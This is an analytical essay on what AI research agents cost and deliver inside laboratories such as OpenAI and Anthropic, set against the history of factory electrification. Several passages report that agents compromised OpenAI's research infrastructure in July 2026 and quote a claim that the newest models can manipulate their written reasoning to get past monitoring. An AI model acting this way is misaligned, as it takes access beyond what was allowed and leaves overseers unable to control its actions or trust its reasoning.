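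Researchers also wrote code faster and ran more experiments. In August, the number of experiments per person running them reached its highest level since OpenAI began counting in January 2025, although the company's supply of chips had also grown a good deal. The number of questions in one of the main internal channels for technical help fell, and one team stopped holding sessions to troubleshoot other people's experiments.

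Anthropic's main published measure is the share of work that Claude leads, rather than spending. In August, Claude led 26% of research and development, meaning that it did most of the work on those tasks from a broad prompt while people supervised. The two companies' figures are hard to compare, because a laboratory could spend heavily on agents that lead little of its work.

### Is $2,400 a day more than a researcher costs?

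METR (2026) assumed that human researchers cost $150 an hour, which comes to $1,200 for an eight-hour day. The daily cost of the median OpenAI researcher's agents passed that figure around the beginning of September and was double it in October. These figures alone do not show that agents were still the more expensive way to do research and that OpenAI used them anyway.

The $2,400 is the price of what the agents consumed, but the cost per result also depends on how much they finished. At METR's rate, $2,400 buys 16 hours of a person's time. If the agents' usable work would have taken a person 20 hours, and checking it took two, the agents were cheaper. If the work would have taken a person only ten hours, the person would have been cheaper. OpenAI's published success rates don't settle which is cheaper because they leave out how many tasks a day's spending covers.

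The running time gives a very rough estimate of the price of agent labor. The top tenth of researchers each used $23,000 or more a day, and the next four tenths used $2,400 or more, so the average over everyone was at least $3,260. Dividing that by 5.7 agent workdays gives at least $570 per agent workday, about half of METR's price for a human one. The true figure must be higher, perhaps by a lot, because this estimate counts the lower half of researchers as spending nothing. An agent's workday also isn't equivalent to a person's, since an agent may finish in ten minutes what takes a person all day, or spend the whole day on an approach that fails.

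METR's wage may also be too low for a leading laboratory. It is $2,400 a day, or $600,000 a year over 250 working days. Epoch AI's rough figures for AI researchers' pay range from around $50,000 for a postdoc to over $30 million for a few stars. OpenAI counts everyone in its research organization as a researcher, including people who manage projects or build infrastructure. The median pay in that group could be above or below $600,000.

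OpenAI also surveyed 101 of its staff on how they value agents relative to colleagues. The median respondent would have given up 40% of their team's headcount, or 30% of its computing power, to keep the best agents for three months. If everyone on a team of ten uses agents at the October median, the agents cost $24,000 a day at list prices, while the four people the team would give up for them cost $4,800 a day at METR's rate. On these figures, OpenAI pays five times as much for the agents as for the labor the team would give up to keep them.

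That ratio shrinks under other assumptions. If a researcher costs $600,000 a year and running an agent costs OpenAI 40% of the list price, the two sums are equal. The survey question was also hypothetical, so no respondent actually had to give up a colleague, and the open-source developers in METR's 2025 trial badly overestimated how much AI had helped them. OpenAI could be paying several times the human cost or about the same, and its published figures are not enough to determine which.

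### Why a laboratory would pay more

Laboratories cannot hire unlimited numbers of good researchers at $1,200 a day. If they could, they would never pay $2,400 a day for an agent that did one researcher's work. A laboratory willing to pay someone $30 million a year must think that person's work is worth at least $120,000 a day, or $15,000 an hour. An agent that costs $2,400 a day pays for itself if it saves this person ten minutes a day. For a researcher who costs $1,200 a day, it would have to save 16 hours a day, which is longer than the working day, so it can only pay for itself by getting extra work done.

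Laboratories also adopt agents for speed. Suppose a laboratory expects its next model to bring in $20 million a day more than its present one, and 1,000 researchers each use $2,400 worth of agents a day during the six months of development. Over 125 working days, the agents cost $300 million. The laboratory recovers that cost if the agents bring the release forward by 15 days, even if it keeps all its researchers.

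If a competitor is about to release a similar model, arriving second may lose customers for good, so finishing a day sooner is worth more than that day's revenue. If every laboratory buys the same speed, none gains a lead, but any that stopped buying it would fall behind. The value of the experiments that the same chips could run instead limits what laboratories will pay for speed.

### What the activity has delivered

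The median researcher's spending on agents rose about 170-fold between late March and October. Few would claim that research sped up nearly as much. OpenAI expects progress to lag behind its activity figures because its researchers will spend more and more of their effort on the tasks that are hardest to automate.

The survey answers imply a modest gain from agents. If losing 40% of the people hurts a team as much as losing 30% of the chips, then at σ = 1 labor has a weight of about 0.41 in research and compute about 0.59. Labor's weight is not far from the one third given by the 2024 estimate of salaries. With these weights, either loss would cut output by about 19%, so the respondents in effect valued the agents at a 23% increase in their team's output. METR estimates a much larger speedup at Anthropic, 1.9 times the historical rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and attributes it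 mostly to AI. The gap is not surprising, because one figure comes from people judging their own team and the other from benchmark scores at a different company.

Gains like these could lead to further gains, because a more capable model helps researchers find the next improvement. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that for progress to keep accelerating without more people or chips, each additional point of capability would have to raise research productivity by 15%, compared with about 9% so far. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks.

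Because gains compound, ten points of progress would multiply research productivity by about four if each point raised it by 15%, but by only 2.4 if each raised it by 9%. At the lower rate, AI still makes research more productive, but not by enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding improvements, so progress would slow if the supply of chips and people stopped growing.

The 9% is a rough calculation. Cunningham and colleagues do not rule out that the return will pass the threshold soon, but the return could also fall if researchers, chips or data run short. Neither percentage includes a price, so a laboratory could pass the threshold while all its agents cost more than people, or reach cost parity on most tasks and stay well below the threshold.

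### What agents need before they can work

An agent is of little use until someone connects it to the data and tools its work requires. One common way to do this is with a plugin, which combines instructions for a task with links to a company's data and software. According to OpenAI's *Enterprise signals*, 95% of active users inside OpenAI use plugins each week, compared with 21% at the outside companies OpenAI calls frontier firms and 9% at typical firms.

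These connections carry more risk in a laboratory. An agent that manages experiments needs permission to start jobs on the cluster, read unreleased work and change code that other teams rely on. Each permission makes the agent more useful but also lets it do more damage, so the laboratory also has to pay for enclosed environments, monitoring and people who respond to alarms.

OpenAI had to make some of this investment quickly. On July 20, 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, it temporarily shut down the service that hosted its training jobs, then restored it with significant new restrictions. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error, on its latest models intended for release. The computing power used for reinforcement learning fell sharply while teams rebuilt their ways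 of working. Until August 6, most experiments on Astra, its newest class of models, only tested the new safeguards.

On August 7, OpenAI confined Astra to higher-security environments because of preliminary evidence that it might have critical hacking abilities. In the following week, the number of chips assigned to Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2%. The number assigned to other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the decline. These percentages imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the chips in the workloads OpenAI analyzed, and that total chip use in those workloads fell by only about 2%.

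So the restriction moved research to other models and idled very few chips. OpenAI probably still lost something, because it had preferred to use those chips for Astra before August 7 and presumably valued the replacement work less. A forecaster who tracked only total computing use would have missed the loss.

Safeguards also take people's time, which token prices don't include. According to EconoTimes, the number of workweeks OpenAI's researchers spent on safety and alignment rose by 77% from January to September, the largest absolute rise of any research area the company tracks. OpenAI links the rise to new hires, staff who changed jobs and the aftermath of July.

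### How far the comparison with factories holds

Factories were slow to electrify after cost parity partly because their old buildings were still usable. A laboratory has no steam engine to wear out, and it can move chips from one use to another within a week, as happened in August. But engineers designed its cluster and code for trusted employees, and the events of July suggest that these are the laboratory's equivalent of a mill built around shafts and belts. Agents ran on them for a while, but the systems then had to be rebuilt to run agents safely. The main repair took weeks because most of it was changes to software and permissions.

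Reorganization is a closer parallel. A factory that replaced its engine with a motor saved a little power, but gained more when it rearranged its machines. OpenAI's median researcher may still be near the first stage. A researcher at the 90th percentile uses nearly ten times as much agent labor by value as the median. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) describes a few users who are comfortable directing many agents and a majority who are more hesitant. Price can hardly explain the difference, since these researchers have the same employer and tools. Some of it must come from the work, since a search through hundreds of settings suits agents better than a delicate change to shared code. If the rest is habit, much of the reorganization is still to come, and the median researcher might take a few months or several years to catch up.

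Factory owners also depended on others to finish the technology, since toolmakers had to redesign lathes and architects had to design new buildings. A laboratory makes the agents it uses, so it can find out where they fail and train the next model on those tasks. The Rundown AI adds that early access to powerful models gives laboratories time to develop ways of working with them. Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026) presents OpenAI's staff as an example of how people use agents once cost, access, training and buy-in are mostly no longer obstacles.

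A company that builds a technology may still be slow to adopt it. AT&T made its own telephone switches but did not convert its last manual exchange until 1978. It had no serious rivals, and it had to change the telephones and habits of millions of customers. AI laboratories compete with each other and can change how they do research without asking customers to learn anything. Competition also removes much of the reason to wait for next year's model. A laboratory that waited would save on reorganization, but its own researchers have to build that model, and they build it faster with this year's agents.

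Agents can help reorganize the laboratories that adopt them, whereas electric motors could not help redesign factories. Agents can write the software that connects them to a laboratory's systems, and OpenAI's researchers say they are very good at troubleshooting the company's research infrastructure. Agents could now do much of the program rewriting that mainframe users spent years doing by hand in the 1990s. But OpenAI's agents do poorly at some infrastructure work, such as the code that runs finished models, and an agent cannot decide how much the company should trust it. Agents therefore shorten the technical part of a reorganization, while people still make the decisions about access and responsibility.

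The factory comparison is least useful for safety rules, because a better motor gave its owner no new reason to restrict where it was used. OpenAI restricted Astra because it was more capable than earlier models, so researchers could use their most capable research agent in the fewest places. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, expects such restrictions to continue. Kahn quotes him as saying that AI progress will "increasingly be bottlenecked by confidence in monitoring". One of the main ways to monitor a model is to read the reasoning it writes out as it works. Pachocki says this is becoming less reliable because the newest models can manipulate that text or do without it. He hopes that laboratories will slow down voluntarily until they share safety standards, and wants governments to make the companies' own safety frameworks mandatory.

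A cost comparison would not show such a slowdown, because agents could be a hundred times cheaper than people and still sit idle while their owner worked out how to supervise them. Pachocki also argues that laboratories need smarter models quickly to build defenses, an argument Kahn calls circular. A company that holds both of Pachocki's views might slow down for weeks at a time, as OpenAI did in July, without ever stopping for long.

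### The case for slow diffusion

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case that AI will spread slowly in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They distinguish progress in AI methods, the building of useful products, and changes in how people and organizations work. In their account, the last step depends on how fast institutions can change, however fast the models improve, and is slowest where mistakes are dangerous. They use the electrification of factories as an example. They also point out that people can take up a technology quickly but use it little. About 40% of American adults had used generative AI by 2024, but by the estimate they cite it assisted only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours.

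One could accept nearly all of this argument and still think laboratories are an exception. Research inside a laboratory is the first of Narayanan and Kapoor's stages, so the institutions that slow the last stage have little effect on it. The work is digital, the staff are enthusiasts, and no patient or bank customer has to trust the result. The objection that use may be shallow also looks weak for researchers whose agents together run for dozens of hours a day.

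Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI might speed up AI research without limit, but they think automation will more likely take on a gradually growing share of the work, since AI developers already rely heavily on AI. OpenAI's figures fit this view in one respect, because gradual automation would involve heavy use of agents under close supervision, and people still often step in on the longer tasks. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect companies to keep control of their systems because poorly controlled AI is bad for business, and the July shutdown could be an example.

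The counterargument is that gradual adoption can still be fast. Claude came to lead about a quarter of Anthropic's research and development within half a year. The July pause lasted two weeks, and in August most of the displaced computing was put to other uses almost at once. If institutional friction inside a laboratory lasts weeks, it hardly matters for a forecast measured in years. This seems right for the tasks that agents already do well, but it is much less certain for the decisions that people have kept, because no laboratory has yet tried to give those up. The speed at which staff took up a coding tool is poor evidence for how fast a company would hand over those decisions.

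Evidence from outside the laboratories fits Narayanan and Kapoor's picture well. About a quarter of American businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau survey figures that *Fortune* reported in December 2026. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, found that use of Codex was nearly universal inside OpenAI but lower and more uneven elsewhere. Axios reports that about 17% of active ChatGPT or Codex users at outside organizations use Codex, up from almost none in August 2025.

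Any financial benefit from AI use is also hard to see yet. Fortune (2026) highlighted an OpenAI study's finding that companies whose employees use AI more do not have significantly higher revenue per employee. This is weak evidence against a benefit, because the revenue figures predate those employees' use of ChatGPT.

Slow adoption elsewhere could still hold back the laboratories by limiting their budgets. Cunningham and colleagues include a second loop in their model, in which AI raises the output of the wider economy and the extra income pays for more chips. A laboratory can rebuild its research around agents in months, but it buys most of its experiment compute with money from customers and investors. If businesses take many years to find agents worth paying for, the laboratory may run short of chips while it still has enough cheap researchers.
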